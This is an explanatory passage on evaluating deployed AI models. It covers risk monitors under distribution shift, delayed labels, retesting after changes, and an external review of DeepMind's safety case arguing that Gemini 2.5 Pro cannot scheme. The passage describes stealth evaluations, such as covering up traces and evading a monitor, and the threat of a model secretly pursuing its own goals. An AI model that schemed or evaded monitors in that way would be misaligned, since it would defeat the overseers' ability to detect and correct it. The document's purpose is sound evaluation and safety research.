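An evaluator can also keep measuring failures while people use the model. The basic method in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss since release and compares it with the loss under the original conditions. It doesn't depend on any assumption about how the cases change, but it requires the correct label for each one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses e-processes for a similar purpose, and marks a cutoff as unreliable if its risk seems too high.

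The null hypothesis for such monitors is usually that no harmful change has occurred. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this null hypothesis and limits the probability of a type-I error, which here is a false alarm. When labels are scarce, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, as with any test whose null hypothesis is "safe". An authority that wants to cap the probability of false certification can instead keep "unsafe" as the null hypothesis and require the model to pass a new test on recent traffic at regular intervals.

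Averaging over the whole period since release can also delay an alarm. Suppose a model fails 0.2% of the time in its first 100,000 uses and 2% of the time after that. The average does not reach 1% until another 80,000 uses, which include about 1,600 failures. A monitor that averages only recent cases would react sooner, but would base each estimate on fewer labels.

Labels may also arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies fraud detection, where customers can take days or weeks to report a false charge. Using about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days and monitored signs that do not require labels, such as changes in the transactions themselves. These signs revealed every simulated change in the mix of transactions, but missed the change in which the transactions looked the same and a different set of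 them was fraudulent. No method can detect such a change from the inputs alone. A medical chatbot could have this problem if a treatment guideline changes, because the questions and answers stay the same but some of the answers are now wrong.

Some monitors need few or no true labels because they use a second model to predict the first one's errors. The evaluator then has to assume that the second model remains accurate after the change. *The Premise Is the Problem* adds that monitors can have the same weakness as the methods they check. If a monitor assumes exchangeable scores, but its scores come from overlapping stretches of data or from a model that keeps adapting, its guarantee may fail. Even a perfect monitor can react only after some failures have happened, so it is a poor safeguard against harms that are unacceptable even once.

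### Retesting after a change

Because a certificate covers only the exact model tested, the evaluator should test again after any change to the model or its prompts, even between releases. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more during a single release than it changed from one release to the next. The researchers cannot tell how much of the variation within a release came from users, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods.

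Retesting replaces the original premise with the assumption that nothing important changes between tests. The developer also has to know about every relevant change, including changes to outside tools the model uses. Repeating old tests only partly helps. OpenAI, for example, checks that new models resist attacks found in earlier rounds, but passing those checks is not evidence about attacks nobody has found yet.

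### Weighing test results against other evidence

A developer can include test results in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind assumed that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and cited tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months.

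For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They looked at whether the tasks reflected the ability in question, whether Gemini clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities the tasks measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

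In nine of the eleven tasks on situational awareness, the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file. Most tasks lasted a single session, while a model in use may have memory, extra tools and information from earlier work. The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative, one on covering up traces and one on evading a monitor. A long strategic task was less informative because a model that plans badly would fail it however stealthy it was.

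The reviewers published no numerical weights because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related. As an illustration, suppose a model with the dangerous ability would have a 50% chance of failing the whole set of tasks because the tasks measure the wrong thing. Failing them would then at most halve the odds that a model has the ability. Repeating the same tasks thousands of times would measure the model's performance on them more precisely, but would not strengthen the evidence about its behavior in use.

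The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. If an AI model with similar access could do comparable damage by accident or in plain sight, even perfect evidence that it lacks stealth would not show that it is safe. DeepMind's argument was mainly about secret scheming, but its headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

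They judged that tests of a model's behavior cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes. They also wanted evidence about how the developer builds and oversees the system, a description of the complete system in use, and a statement of what observations would invalidate the safety case. They were deliberately looking for reasons to think the system unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or written it only as research.
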